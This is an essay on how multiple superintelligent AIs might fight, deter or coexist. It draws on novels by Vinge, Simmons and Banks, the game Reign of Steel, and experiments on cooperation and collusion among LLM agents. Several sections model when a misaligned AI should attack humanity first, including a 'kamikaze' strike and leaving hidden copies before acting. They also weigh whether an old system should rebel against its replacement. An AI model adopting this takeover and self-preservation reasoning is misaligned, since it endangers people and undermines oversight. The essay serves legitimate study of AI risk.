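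A device called Countermeasure, which a refugee ship carried from the archive, finally stops the Blight. Countermeasure pushes the Slow Zone outwards by thousands of light years, and the Blight dies because nothing like it can exist there. The surge also catches the Blight's fleet thirty light years short of its target, and none of the remaining ships could get there in less than about a thousand years. Thousands of civilisations collapse at the same moment, and trillions of people die.

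The author's invented physics restrains the Blight far more than rival minds do, though they help. Old One passes on part of its knowledge as it dies, and some being beyond the Powers built Countermeasure and had used it against the Blight before. But Countermeasure works only because thought in the novel depends on location. The nearest equivalent in known physics is signal delay, which prevents a mind spread over light years from making quick joint decisions. That delay might protect a distant rival for a while, but it wouldn't protect two systems on the same planet from each other.

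Eliezer Yudkowsky, later well known for his warnings about AI, objected in a 1996 mailing-list message that Vinge's Powers are far too limited. He wrote that a real Power would not fade out after ten years, would not be surprised by the Blight, and would work out how to rewrite the Zones whenever it liked. The complaint about surprise seems the weakest, because the Blight is also superintelligent and can try to hide from its equals. The complaint about the Zones is harder to answer, because if one device can alter a law of nature, others presumably can too.

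*List of Zone Barriers*, another mailing-list post, calls the Zones an ad hoc way to put mortals and Powers in the same story. It playfully suggests that the Zones might themselves be a superintelligence centred on the Unthinking Depths. This mind would use up whatever thought is made of, leaving little for anyone nearby. In that version, the Blight was caught stealing from a much stronger mind, so the galaxy already had something close to a ruler.

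We learn little from either reading about how ordinary Powers keep the peace among themselves. A comment on *LLMs Through the Eyes of Vinge* points out that Vinge avoids saying what the Powers are doing, apart from the fragments of action that the characters see. The novel is better evidence of what a single determined conqueror could do to a galaxy that did not expect one.

### Factions inside one actor

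In Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* (1989) and *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), a civilisation of AIs called the TechnoCore runs the farcasters, portals that let people step from one planet to another. Humans deal with the TechnoCore mostly as a single ally, but it is split into three factions. The Stables want to keep humanity alive, the Volatiles want to get rid of it, and the Ultimates care mainly about creating a godlike Ultimate Intelligence.

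The factions cannot easily make war on one another because they all live inside the farcaster network and would be fighting in their own home. A faction that wanted to strike first would need somewhere else to live, and the peace would become less secure if one of them found it. VIRGIL and CISSUS share no such home. Living in the same network also exposes every faction to a single attack. When the human leader Meina Gladstone learns where the Core lives, she orders her forces to destroy the network, and much of human civilisation falls apart with it. Enough of the Core survives to reappear in the later novels as a secret partner of the Catholic Church.

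### The argument for striking first

*AGI Battle Royale* is about systems that would need years to gather enough power for a takeover. It assumes that most of them would be maximisers, which pursue one fixed goal without limit. A system that wants to turn the universe into paperclips cannot share it with one that wants pencils. New rivals keep arriving, including updated versions of existing systems. If an old version wants red paperclips and the new one wants blue, the old version gains nothing if the new one wins.

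Every system then faces the same dilemma. Waiting makes it stronger, but waiting also gives it more enemies. The essay expresses a system's chance of ending up in control at time *t* as

*S*(*t*) = *P*(*t*) / *N*(*t*),

where *P* is its chance of defeating humanity and *N* is the number of competing systems, itself included, adjusted for how strong they are. *P* might start at 1 percent and grow exponentially until it reaches 100 percent.

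If *P*, the chance of defeating humanity, grows faster than *N*, the number of systems, the system should wait until *P* stops rising and then attack. Suppose *P* doubles every year while *N* grows by half. Victory over humanity is certain after about 6.6 years, but by then there are about 15 systems, so the overall chance is just under 7 percent. A plan that is ready in half the time but has only a 50 percent chance against humanity raises the overall chance to about 13 percent, because only about four systems exist by then. Even a system willing to wait should therefore prefer a fast, risky plan to a slow, safe one.

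If *N* grows faster than *P*, the system's chances are best on its first day, so it should attack at once, even at odds of a hundred to one. The essay calls this the kamikaze scenario. Oddly, it means that the systems worst at improving themselves attack first. An early draft of *A Fire Upon the Deep* used a similar idea. Vinge recalls in *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep* that an empire in the draft unleashed the Blight in a desperate effort to avoid losing a war, whereas in the finished book careless researchers release it.

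The essay's author thinks taking over the world is very hard and early systems will be fairly dumb, and so expects *N* to outrun *P*. In that case, repeated failed attacks, sabotage between versions and systems informing on each other would warn humans well before a competent takeover. The author accepts that little of this applies if the first system can overpower everyone within months.

### When waiting is safer

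The kamikaze result assumes a system that expects to be destroyed if it doesn't attack, and so should take even a 1 percent chance of total victory. If the same system could count on 2 percent of the world's resources by living peacefully with the others, attacking would be a mistake, even if it valued every extra paperclip equally. The gamble would be worse still for a system that cared less about each additional share. One reader of the essay suggested that red and blue maximisers could divide the universe 70 to 30 according to their strength. Another replied that each would keep scheming to take the other's portion, so a system can rely on its peaceful share only if something protects it.

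The essay also too readily treats every difference in goals as total. A company that updates its system will probably keep most of what the old version was trained to value. If the successor would achieve 90 percent of the old version's goals, being replaced would sacrifice a tenth of them, and a rebellion that is unlikely to succeed and might achieve none of them looks foolish.

The essay uses a table of scores to explain why cooperation between systems would break down. Each of two systems can attack or wait, and the first number in each cell is the score of the system choosing the row.

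| | Other attacks | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 20, 20 | 51, 10 |
| **Wait** | 10, 51 | 50, 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Attacking scores higher whatever the other does, so both attack and get 20 when they could have had 50. But the temptation to betray a peaceful partner is tiny, since it raises the attacker's score from 50 to 51. Suppose that attacking a peaceful system also costs the attacker *c* points, because a third system notices and retaliates. Once *c* is more than 1, the best reply to a system that waits is to wait. The decision then depends on trust. Waiting is better if the chance that the other system will wait is greater than

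10 / (9 + *c*).

A system has to be about 91 percent sure of the other before it waits if the loss is 2 points, but only more than 50 percent sure if the loss is 11 points.

How much a failed attack hurts the attacker depends on whether others can identify and reach the attacker afterwards. When Forbin sabotages the warheads in *Colossus*, Colossus can do both, because it watches him constantly and has missiles to retaliate with. A system that can attack through hijacked computers, or leave a hidden copy elsewhere before it acts, risks much less. A failed attack on humans also harms systems that had no part in it, since people will tighten security everywhere. Stronger systems that are content to wait therefore have a reason to stop the reckless ones, or to inform on them and gain some human trust.

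More rivals can also make an attack riskier. The essay describes a "crabs-in-a-bucket" scenario, in which all the systems combine against whichever is about to win. In the formula above, additional systems are only a reason to hurry. If they would join forces against an attacker, they are also a reason not to attack, and a world with many systems might be calmer than one with three or four. This requires the others to notice the threat in time. In Vinge's galaxy, nobody organises against the Blight until it has already taken several civilisations.

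Even a system that benefits from peace may strike if it expects to fall behind. The political scientist James Fearon, in a 1995 article on why rational states go to war, treated this as a problem of commitment, because a rising power cannot bind itself to be generous once it is stronger. Suppose a system has a 40 percent chance of winning everything now, and expects its share to shrink to 10 percent if it waits. Unless the rival can offer it something lasting, it gains by fighting whenever the war would do it damage worth less than 30 percent of everything at stake. This argument for striking first is harder to answer than the kamikaze argument because it doesn't require maximisers or incompatible goals, though it does require a large shift in power. If the system expected its share to fall only from 40 percent to 38, the damage from almost any war would outweigh the benefit.

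### If defence is easier than attack

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to do harm in some field compared with preventing it. One can express it as a number *k*, the resources an attacker needs for each unit that the defender has. A system with resources *s* can then defeat one with resources *r* if

*s* > *k* × *r*.

When *k* is one third, a system can destroy a rival that is equally strong or even twice as strong, so whichever attacks first wins, and all the systems know this. When *k* is 3, a system can't destroy an equal rival, or even one with half its resources.

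Easier defence also raises the score in the essay's table for a system that waits and gets attacked, which the essay puts at 10. If that score rises above 20, and attacking a peaceful system takes more than 1 point off the attacker's score, waiting is better whatever the other system does. Neither system then has to trust the other, so the peace is much sturdier than one that depends on being 91 percent sure of a rival's good intentions.

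In *Sea of Rust*, the One World Intelligences fight because they fear attack, so better defences would probably have saved some of them. Better defences would have made little difference in *Colossus*, where the machines can apparently shoot down each other's missiles whenever they choose, and merge anyway because they want the same thing.

For software, *k* probably varies with the kind of attack. Backups in several countries make a system hard to destroy, but they help much less against an intruder who quietly changes its goals, since the changes may reach the backups before anyone notices. An attacker who learns how to exploit a shared component, like the Skroderiders' carts, can also defeat many defenders at once. A system that is safe from missiles may still fall to a break-in, so the lowest *k* matters more than the average. Rivals may not know its value until one of them attacks, and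 an overconfident system could start a war it was bound to lose.

Strong defences also protect the leader. With *k* at 3, followers need 30 units of resources to defeat a leader with 10, so three followers with 9 units each would need a fourth to join them. A coalition that could easily have stopped the leader when attack and defence were equal may therefore be unable to stop it from growing.

The outcome then depends on how fast the leader pulls away. If capabilities double every month, a leader one month ahead never gets past a *k* of 3, but if they double every week, it gets past 3 easily.

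## Shared norms and reputation in Iain M. Banks's Culture

Banks's Minds could fight at least as destructively as the machines in *Sea of Rust*, since the largest ships each have the power of a big state or even a whole planet. Yet the Minds mostly live in peace, without a ruler, courts or written laws. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) explains why Banks thought such an order could last for thousands of years. In *Excession*, published two years later, several Minds break the rules that the essay describes.

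### Why nobody can govern the ships

Banks argues that a siege, which a state can use against a rebellious town on a planet, rarely works in space. A ship or habitat has to produce nearly everything it needs anyway, and one with engines can leave. A government can still destroy it, because the inhabitants depend on fragile life support, but would lose whatever it would have produced. Killing rebels also tends to create more of them. Banks guesses that a government that kills a hundred will face two or three hundred by the end of the day.

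The Culture began about nine thousand years ago, when ships and habitats from seven or eight humanoid species helped one another to stay free of the states and companies that had produced them. Banks admits that the movement could easily have failed then, and supposes that earlier ones did. He argues that the controlling powers have to defeat every such movement, since the rebels need to succeed only once.

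Once the Culture exists, the same reasoning works against it, because it has to defeat every would-be conqueror to survive. If each century brought a 1 percent chance of a successful conquest, the Culture would have only about a 40 percent chance of lasting ninety centuries. Something has to keep the risk per century far below 1 percent, and the difficulty of governing ships from a distance doesn't obviously do so.

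The argument also assumes that an attacker can't capture a ship and put it to work, as the minds in *Sea of Rust* do with robots. *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* (Fetlińska, 2018) quotes a passage from early in *Excession* in which a drone (an independent robot, usually about as intelligent as a human) flees a starship while something takes over the ship's mind. Later in the novel, one Culture warship seizes control of another. If an attacker could capture ships reliably, it would keep their output, and Banks's main economic reason for leaving rebels alone would disappear.

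### Every ship holds the whole civilisation

The Culture's General Systems Vehicles are ships several kilometres long, with millions of inhabitants. Each has all the Culture's knowledge and can do anything that anyone in the Culture can do. Banks compares them to pieces of a hologram, each of which contains the whole picture. Norman's *The Culture of 'The Culture'* quotes Banks's novel *Surface Detail* (2010), which describes a civilisation with no centre or home planet, in which any one of these ships could rebuild everything from scratch.

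A surprise attack on the Culture therefore has no obvious target. Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each ship, and one survivor is enough to rebuild. The chance of destroying all of a hundred ships is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. The Culture used its mobility in its war against the Idirans, a religious empire. A passage of *Consider Phlebas*, quoted in Heath's *Why the Culture Wins*, describes how the Culture spent the first phase retreating and building warships, with almost the whole galaxy to hide in. It could move or abandon even its giant ring-shaped habitats, called Orbitals. The Idirans had far more to defend because they had sworn to hold everything they took.

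The calculation depends on the ships failing independently. A shared weakness would remove this protection, as it did for Vinge's Skroderiders. Banks seems to have seen the danger, because in *Matter* (2008) each Mind writes its own operating system, which makes a single attack on all of them much harder.

Sharing knowledge also keeps any one ship from getting far ahead. Damnjanović (2023), in *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism*, notes that technology in the Culture changes very slowly. If capability doubled once in a thousand years, a ship with a ten-year lead would be less than 1 percent more capable than the others. But nobody forces a ship to share what it learns, and the Minds in *Excession* sometimes hide major discoveries from one another. It would be much harder for a present-day AI system to be this independent. Even if it copied itself to data centres in several countries,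 the copies would depend on the same few chip factories and on power supplies that governments can cut.

### Minds that other Minds design

Other AIs have designed the Culture's AIs for nearly all of its history. Banks says the designers work within very broad limits, but they design every new mind to want to live, have experiences and understand things, and to enjoy its own thinking. The galaxy is largely unexplored and full of other civilisations, so a mind with these wants has plenty to do without dominating anyone.

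*Look to Windward* (2000) offers a more cautious reason for shaping minds. A civilisation that builds something cleverer than itself would be foolish to build something that hated it. According to Fetlińska, when civilisations in the novel tried to build "perfect" AIs with none of their makers' values or character, the AIs almost immediately chose to Sublime, which means leaving the material universe for good. In Banks's fiction, the minds least attached to others therefore leave, and those that remain are more peaceful than a random sample of possible minds would be. A real designer could not count on an AI built without that attachment to leave.

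Banks also thinks an AI would find it mad and, worse, boring to fill the galaxy with copies of itself, because interest comes from the unknown and a uniform universe would contain nothing unknown. He allows that self-copying machines turn up now and then, but expects cleverer minds with wider interests to adjust the machines' software and befriend them.

Boredom is weak protection against self-copying if even one mind in a million doesn't feel it. If that mind and its copies doubled in number every year while the others made no copies, they would match the others in about twenty years. A reader of Heath's essay similarly objects that, among the Culture's people, the groups with the most descendants will eventually replace everyone else. Another reader replies that this happens only if the children keep their parents' outlook. Human children often don't keep it, but an exact copy of a program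 starts with all of the original's tastes.

A mind might also copy itself to serve some other goal, even if it doesn't value copies. A curious mind could visit more stars with a thousand ships than with one, and a mind afraid of attack might want spares. Banks ultimately relies on other minds to notice a self-copier while it is still weak and adjust its software "a bit", though a system that can't refuse changes to itself, even slight ones, is no longer an independent power.

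### Manners in place of law

When someone behaves badly in the Culture, people stop speaking to them, stop inviting them to things, and post sarcastic anonymous articles about them on the information network. Banks calls these the normal ways of enforcing manners. For murder, which includes destroying an AI's personality, the Culture offers treatment and assigns the murderer a slap-drone, a machine that follows them for the rest of their life and makes sure they never murder again.

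People who crave power usually get it in elaborate games, many of them in virtual reality. Someone who would rather rule a real planet can fly a ship to one, but Contact, the branch of the Culture that deals with other civilisations, can follow and interfere. Anyone who renounces the Culture loses its technology, and Contact supervises their arrival elsewhere so that they don't start with too great an advantage.

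A small number of AIs have similar personality problems. The Culture lets such a machine choose between co-operative redesign, a more limited role, and a similarly constrained exile. It can't stay as it is, with all its powers and no supervision. Manners may be enough to deal with a rude guest, but these arrangements work only if somebody can overpower a machine that refuses all three options. One Mind would be enough to overpower a drone, but several might have to act together against a powerful Mind.

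Banks disperses political power as well. Anyone can propose a referendum at any time, every human or machine it affects has one vote, and the local Mind usually carries out the decision. One of the few rules the Culture follows closely is that the more a person wants power, the less they should get. This rule is hard to apply to the Minds, since each already runs a ship or habitat and no election could remove its intelligence.

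Reputation still matters to the Minds, partly because they have little else to want. They can make almost anything except another independent Mind's trust or company. Fetlińska describes ships gossiping about what became of their former passengers. Some ships fly side by side for a while to converse properly instead of exchanging messages. A ship Mind with a good reputation may later run an Orbital with billions of inhabitants. A Mind that is shunned therefore loses pleasures and opportunities it can't easily replace.

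### A plot, an outcast and a secession

The plotters in *Excession* belong to the Interesting Times Gang, an informal group of Minds managing the Culture's response to a black sphere that seems older than the universe. They want to stop the Affront, a species that tortures its subjects and its own females for pleasure, but the Affront has been seeking friendly relations and the Culture has no excuse to attack. The plotters manipulate the Affront into stealing a store of mothballed Culture warships, so that the Culture will have to go to war.

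Concern for reputation shapes the crime here but doesn't prevent it. A society that judges its members by what they appear to do gives unscrupulous members good reason to manipulate appearances. If the conspirators didn't care what others thought, they could attack openly. Instead, they go to great trouble to look like victims because other Minds would condemn an aggressor.

According to Kirkus Reviews, some Minds begin to suspect others of conspiring. Details in TV Tropes, a user-written wiki, suggest that force then plays a large part in stopping the plotters. A warship called the *Killing Time* sends copies of its mind to other ships for safekeeping and attacks the stolen fleet alone. It takes control of the *Attitude Adjuster*, the warship that helped the plotters, and drives it to conclude that its guilt is unforgivable and to kill itself. Another ship, the *Sleeper Service*, reveals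 about 80,000 warships it has built in secret. The sphere vanishes, the short war ends, and the surviving plotters are apparently punished in some way.

The *Sleeper Service* is more worrying for Banks's system than the plotters are. It poses as an Eccentric, a ship that has partly left the Culture, while secretly working for Special Circumstances, the Culture's covert-operations branch. Another ship follows it, much as the rules for exile would suggest, but the *Sleeper Service* has turned most of its spare mass into engines and escapes at more than 230,000 times the speed of light. Nobody suspected that it was building a fleet of warships. It uses them to stop a war, but for decades the Culture depended on its good intentions without knowing it.

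The Minds could have discovered both secrets by reading each other's thoughts, but their strongest taboo forbids it. Fetlińska quotes the novel's remark that thought and memory are practically the only private property the Culture recognises. The taboo protects weaker minds from stronger ones, and a Mind that allowed exceptions could never be sure that its own thoughts were safe. Because of the taboo, the Minds know one another mainly by their actions, so a patient plotter can keep a good reputation until it acts.

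One ship, the *Grey Area*, openly breaks the taboo by reading the minds of people it suspects of atrocities. It makes one old soldier relive the deaths of genocide victims. Other ships despise it and call it Meatfucker, and some doubt that it still belongs to the Culture. But none seriously tries to stop it, and it carries on, apparently because it cares more about punishing murderers than about being liked.

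The largest dispute in the Culture's history ended in a separation. Before the Idiran War, ships and habitats voted independently on whether to fight, and the minority, called the Peace faction, declared itself neutral. The majority let the faction go, even though the war killed more than 851 billion, by Heath's figure. Millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals are still outside the main Culture because the main Culture won't renounce the future use of force.

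Dispersal helped make this possible, since nobody had to divide a capital city or a coastline. The pacifists' aims also helped, because the Culture lets people leave freely if they only want to be left alone, though it sends someone after a would-be emperor. A hostile group that left with a war fleet would test its tolerance much more. In *Excession*, a few Minds try to start a war without a vote, and Damnjanović notes that the novel weakens the claim that the Culture decides matters by referendum.

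### When ostracism is enough

A repeated game gives a rough idea of which offences shunning can deter. Suppose that a Mind gains *g* once by breaking a norm, and that the others respond by withholding co-operation, which costs it *l* in every later round. The Mind values each round at δ times the round before it, where δ is between 0 and 1. A low δ may mean that the Mind is impatient, or that it doubts there will be another round. Its later losses are δ*l*, then δ²*l*, and so on, which add up to δ*l*/(1 − δ). Ostracism deters the offence if

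δ*l* / (1 − δ) ≥ *g*.

With *g* = 10 and *l* = 1, δ has to be at least 10/11, or about 0.91. The total loss rises steeply as δ approaches 1.

| δ | Total later loss when *l* = 1 | Enough to deter a gain of 10? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | No |
| 0.9 | 9 | No |
| 0.99 | 99 | Yes |
| 0.999 | 999 | Yes |

Minds that expect to live among the same neighbours for thousands of years should put great weight on their future dealings (a very high discount factor, δ), so the Culture is well suited to enforcing norms through reputation. Mild penalties, such as a loss of invitations, can add up to a large one over that time. But δ drops sharply for a Mind that is about to Sublime or leave the galaxy, and it may also be lower for Banks's warships, whose designers give them a taste for a glorious death.

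Secrecy lowers the expected penalty. If the others catch only one offender in ten, the expected loss at a δ of 0.99 falls from 99 to 9.9, slightly too little to deter an offense that gains 10. The conspirators in *Excession* presumably thought they had a good chance of escaping detection. They also valued their gain very highly, because they believed they were saving the Affront's victims from endless torture, and shunning works poorly against anyone who thinks the cause is worth a ruined reputation.

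The *Grey Area* gains something every time it reads a mind, so the formula's one-off gain doesn't fit it well. If it gains *g* in every round, starting now, and loses *l* in every later round, shunning deters it only if δ*l* is at least *g*. Even an infinitely patient ship will carry on if it enjoys the offence more than it minds the isolation. To stop it, the others would have to make isolation more painful or use force.

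### When an attacker can remove those who would punish it

The formula assumes that the other Minds will still be able to shun the attacker. If one attack can destroy or enslave all of them, the attacker's later losses are zero, and any gain makes the attack worthwhile. Raising δ to 0.999 makes no difference, because δ only changes how much those later losses count.

An attack will usually be a gamble. Let *p* be the chance that it removes everyone who would punish the attacker, and suppose that success also brings an extra *w* in every later round, such as control of the others' resources. If the attack fails, the attacker loses *l* in every later round as before. The others deter it if

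(1 − *p*) δ*l* / (1 − δ) ≥ *g* + *p* δ*w* / (1 − δ).

For a very patient Mind, the single gain *g* hardly matters, and the condition becomes *p* ≤ *l*/(*l* + *w*). With *l* = 1 and *w* = 9, the attack is worthwhile if it has more than a 10 percent chance of success. Patience doesn't help here as it did with ordinary offences, because a patient Mind also values a permanent victory more.

The others can raise the threshold by threatening something worse than shunning. If they would destroy a failed attacker, and its existence is worth 9 per round to it, *l* rises to 9 and the attack is worthwhile only if it has a better than even chance of success. They can also lower *p*, and the Culture's dispersal and self-sufficient ships matter most here. An attacker that must find and defeat millions of well-armed ships scattered across a galaxy has almost no chance of removing every system that would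 judge it, whereas an attacker that is one of three systems on a single planet has to defeat only two.

### Force, founding values and good manners

Boris the Brave's *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, an essay from September 2025, reads the novels against their apparent message. It points out that other superintelligences in Banks's universe don't share the Minds' values, so intelligence alone can't explain why the Minds are benevolent. Minds sometimes drift into strange ideas, and the Culture destroys a few that go completely rogue. The essay infers that other misaligned Minds behave, or leave, because they expect to lose a fight. On this reading, strength and monitoring keep the established Minds in charge and the founders' values locked in.

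The essay isn't fully reliable on the plot. Its author admitted in the comments that an AI system used to help recall *Excession* had invented a ship, which has since been removed from the text. But much of the argument about force doesn't depend on disputed plot details, because Banks himself describes lifelong escorts, supervised exiles and machines that must accept redesign or a smaller role. Banks's essay presents these as rare exceptions, but even rare exceptions can sustain the whole order if everyone else knows they could face the same treatment.

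The claim about locked-in values is less convincing. Over thousands of years, the Minds built by the founders have designed successors, which have designed their own successors. Small changes at each step could add up unless somebody checked each generation against the original, and the taboo on reading minds rules out the most direct check. The Eccentrics, the Peace faction and the *Grey Area* also suggest that the values can vary a good deal. Only a smaller core seems to stay fixed, including a dislike of domination and some concern for weaker beings. Banks doesn't say how the founders came to agree on even that much. In a 2010 interview, he told Roberts (2014) that there had probably been a lot of conflict in the Culture's history but that he had never worked it out.

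Rumpala (2012), in *Artificial intelligences and political organization*, takes the Culture's anarchist principles more seriously. Rumpala reads the Culture as a community in which intelligent machines do most of the work of running things, leaving the population free for other pursuits. The paper compares the novels with several traditions of anarchist thought and finds that they raise problems those traditions have yet to deal with. For example, anarchists usually hope to abolish the state by spreading its tasks among people of roughly equal power. The Culture has no state, but a Mind that runs an Orbital knows and controls more than any government ever did.

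Heath calls the Culture a benevolent technocracy and thinks that technology has replaced many of its institutions. A society in which a drone can follow every serious offender, for example, hardly needs a criminal justice system. Heath argues more broadly that the Culture lasts because it is extremely good at spreading. Contact finds other societies and nudges them towards the Culture's values, and the work also gives the Culture's own citizens a purpose. This would help explain why so few of them rebel. It explains less about the Minds, which could agree completely about spreading the Culture and still fight over how to do it, and the plotters in *Excession* nearly cause such a fight.

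Heath also says that the Culture is hardly a political body in the traditional sense. Damnjanović disagrees, arguing that its members share an identity and will use violence to protect their values. The dispute matters for stability because, if the Culture were only a set of habits, nobody would be responsible for stopping a rogue Mind. In practice, Contact and Special Circumstances take on that responsibility. Special Circumstances does much of its work in secret, and although it was the organisation best placed to catch a hidden fleet, it employed the *Sleeper Service* and was hiding one itself.

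In the essay and *Excession*, good design seems to do the most to keep the peace, because a Mind that doesn't want to rule doesn't have to be deterred. Manners deal with small offences among Minds that care what other Minds think of them. When design and manners both fail, the Minds can use force, and the Culture is spread out enough to give defenders time to use it. The Culture's order would be much more fragile without good design, since Banks never explains how the Minds would identify a traitor that behaved well.

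### Reputation among language-model agents

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems develop norms of this kind. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (December 2024), Vallinder and Hughes had language models play a game in which each could give resources to a partner, who received twice the amount given. Players could see how their partners had treated others. The half of each generation with the most resources survived, and newcomers saw the survivors' strategies before choosing their own. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than groups of GPT-4o. When the researchers let players spend resources to punish one another, Claude's groups did better still, but the other two models' groups did not benefit. Even Claude's groups could become more or less co-operative depending on how the run began.

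Several experiments in 2025 came closer to ostracism. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren and colleagues let agents gossip about one another and cut their links to agents they distrusted. Co-operation, which collapsed without these measures, held up, and exploitative agents became isolated. The agents tended to share good news about others more than bad news, which could allow an offender to find new victims before they heard about its behaviour.

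An agent that punishes too harshly causes a different problem. The formula above assumes a permanent penalty, which is the strongest deterrent but can turn one accident into a permanent feud when messages go astray or agents make mistakes. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata et al., 2025) found that GPT-4 never co-operated again with a partner that had betrayed it once, but became more forgiving when the researchers told it that the other player might make mistakes.

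Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested something very like δ in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* by running prisoner's dilemma tournaments with different chances that each round would be the last. When that chance was high, Google's Gemini mostly stopped co-operating, as the formula implies a selfish player should. OpenAI's models kept co-operating and did badly as a result. Claude was the most willing to resume co-operating after a betrayal. The difference suggests that training can produce agents, like those Banks's designers build, that co-operate more than their own interests require, but that such agents need protection from less scrupulous ones.

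More reasoning didn't reliably make agents more co-operative in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025). Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave models a common fund to contribute to and let them spend their own resources on rewarding or punishing one another. Some ordinary models kept co-operating at a high level, while OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, often free-rode on the others' contributions. This gives little support to Banks's hope that greater intelligence brings better manners.

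Groups can also settle on a norm without anyone proposing it, and a determined minority can replace it. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) rewarded pairs of agents for choosing the same name from a list. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters, but the whole population came to use one name. When the researchers added enough agents that always chose a different name, the population switched to it. A committed faction might put similar pressure on a norm against attacking others, though the experiment tested only a harmless choice of name.

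The models in these experiments were several generations old by late 2026, so the ranking of the companies is probably weak evidence about their present systems. No player could delete the others or take control of the rules, so the games were much safer than Banks's galaxy and tested the repeated-game condition where it is most likely to hold.

In *Institutional AI*, an experiment from early 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a written norm with an enforced one. They had language models run competing firms in a simulated market, where the firms could profit by quietly dividing the market between them. Without any rules, severe collusion occurred in half of the runs. Instructions that forbade collusion made no reliable difference. When a separate program monitored the firms for signs of collusion and imposed published penalties, severe cases fell to about 6 percent of runs. That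 program stood outside the market and the firms could not attack it, whereas the Culture's Minds can be policed only by one another.

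## Dividing the world by treaty and deterring attack

Systems that share no values and have no one to police them can still agree to keep out of one another's territory. In the game *Reign of Steel*, eighteen AIs do this after exterminating most of humanity, and their treaty is ten years old and failing when the game begins. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 policy paper, instead predicts that the threat of sabotage by rivals will deter states from building a dominant AI.

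### Why the machines chose partition

In *Reign of Steel*, the first conscious computer, Overmind, runs in Manila and calculates that humanity will destroy itself within 25 to 50 years, probably taking Overmind with it. It secretly awakens about a dozen other supercomputers and gives each a region to manage. Together they release plagues and then wage open war on humanity. By the time they win, in about 2037, they disagree about whether to kill or enslave the survivors and what to do with the Earth's resources.

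The AIs in Manila, London and Berlin then broker a treaty, the Manila Protocols. It makes eighteen zones permanent, each under a single AI, and sets rules for trade and the use of resources. The AIs create six new minds to run disputed territories, and agree that nobody will create any more.

The AIs agreed to partition easily because most of them already ran a region, and the treaty largely confirmed what they had. A war would have weakened the AIs that fought it and strengthened the position of those that stayed out. Giving disputed land to a new AI also kept either claimant from gaining an advantage over the other. TV Tropes' *GURPS Reign of Steel* gives South America as an example. Humans had destroyed the AI in Buenos Aires early in the war, and the other AIs feared what the AI called Mexico City would do with all of Latin America, so they created a new AI, Caracas, to rule the continent.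 Caracas became Mexico City's worst enemy because it wants to preserve nature, while Mexico City wants to destroy all organic life.

The Protocols settle which AI owns which land. This suits an AI that can pursue its goals within its own borders. Paris mainly wants to build radio telescopes and listen for aliens, and Moscow collects what is left of libraries and museums, so neither needs its neighbours' land. But some signatories care most about what happens on land they don't own. Zaire wants to exterminate humans everywhere, and neither it nor Mexico City would be satisfied with less than the whole planet.

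### An accident that crosses borders

In 2042, a nanotechnology experiment by the AI in Brisbane devastates New Zealand and threatens to spread. The AIs quarrel over who should pay to contain it, which leads to a second agreement, the Brisbane Accord. It bans activities whose effects might cross a border. Some AIs sign grudgingly, and others think it doesn't go far enough.

The first treaty had left each AI free to take risks at the others' expense. If an accident harmed all eighteen zones equally, Brisbane would bear one eighteenth of the damage but keep everything it learned from the experiment. A selfish Brisbane would therefore run the experiment even if the expected damage were seventeen times the benefit. Making Brisbane pay for the damage would correct this for small accidents, but not for one that destroyed most of the planet, because nobody would be left to enforce the payment. It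 makes more sense to ban such experiments in advance.

The Accord is hard to apply because almost anything might have effects across a border. By sterilising its own zone, Mexico City damages the whole continent's environment. Humans flee the harsher zones for the milder ones, and Zaire's machines chase them into Paris's territory, where Paris has started shooting the machines. If the AIs enforced the Accord strictly, each would have a say in nearly everything the others did, which partition was supposed to prevent. But if they enforced it loosely, Brisbane could carry on as before. They have no court to decide between these readings and no system responsible for enforcing either.

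### How the order wears down

Tokyo has broken the ban on new AIs by building four lesser minds to help manage its zone. They rebelled and are now trying to take the zone. Tokyo hides this from the other AIs because it fears they would punish it. Its neighbours would presumably want early warning, but the treaty gives Tokyo a reason to keep quiet until it has lost control completely. Leniency for members that report their own accidents might have made everyone safer.

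Cheating of this kind is hard to rule out with so many members. Even if each zone has only a 1 percent chance per year of secretly creating another mind, the chance that all eighteen comply for ten years is 0.99^180, or about 16 percent. Satellites can count factories and armies, but a new mind may be a program on computers its owner already had. The treaty also can't bind minds that the signatories don't know about. Tranquillity, an American computer on the Moon, survived a nuclear attack that the others thought had destroyed it, and has decided to side with humanity.

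Vancouver seized part of the Russian Far East during the war, and the Protocols froze the borders where the fighting stopped. Moscow wants the land back, so it arms local nomads and carries out deniable attacks. According to TV Tropes, Moscow once sent several hundred combat robots to a Vancouver factory to be painted. The factory went rogue and used the robots against the force Vancouver sent to retake it, and Moscow asked Vancouver for compensation.

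The treaty forbids open war, so the AIs use hacking, robot spies and human rebels instead. Strategists called a similar pattern in the Cold War the stability–instability paradox, in which two powers that both expect to avoid a major war may feel freer to fight minor ones. Minor attacks are hard to punish when the victim can't identify the attacker. Zaire sends disguised assassins into Washington's zone, a clear breach of the Accord. Washington knows someone is attacking it but doesn't suspect Zaire. Many of the AIs also suspect each other of secretly running VIRUS, a worldwide human resistance network, but nobody can prove it either way.

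Even a treaty that everyone obeyed would come under strain if the zones grew at different speeds. Suppose two zones start equal, and one doubles its strength every 12 months while the other takes 15. After *t* months, the first is stronger by a factor of

2^(*t*/12 − *t*/15) = 2^(*t*/60).

It is twice as strong after five years and three times as strong after about eight. By then, a neighbour that was safe because attackers needed a three-to-one advantage would no longer be safe, although no border had moved. The weakest AIs in the game already face this problem. Orbital officially controls all of Earth orbit except New Delhi's space station, but others ignore its rules because it can't retaliate. They also press Orbital not to help Luna, the AI on the Moon, build industry. Beijing's simulations predict a war over resources, so it is building a starship to leave before the war starts.

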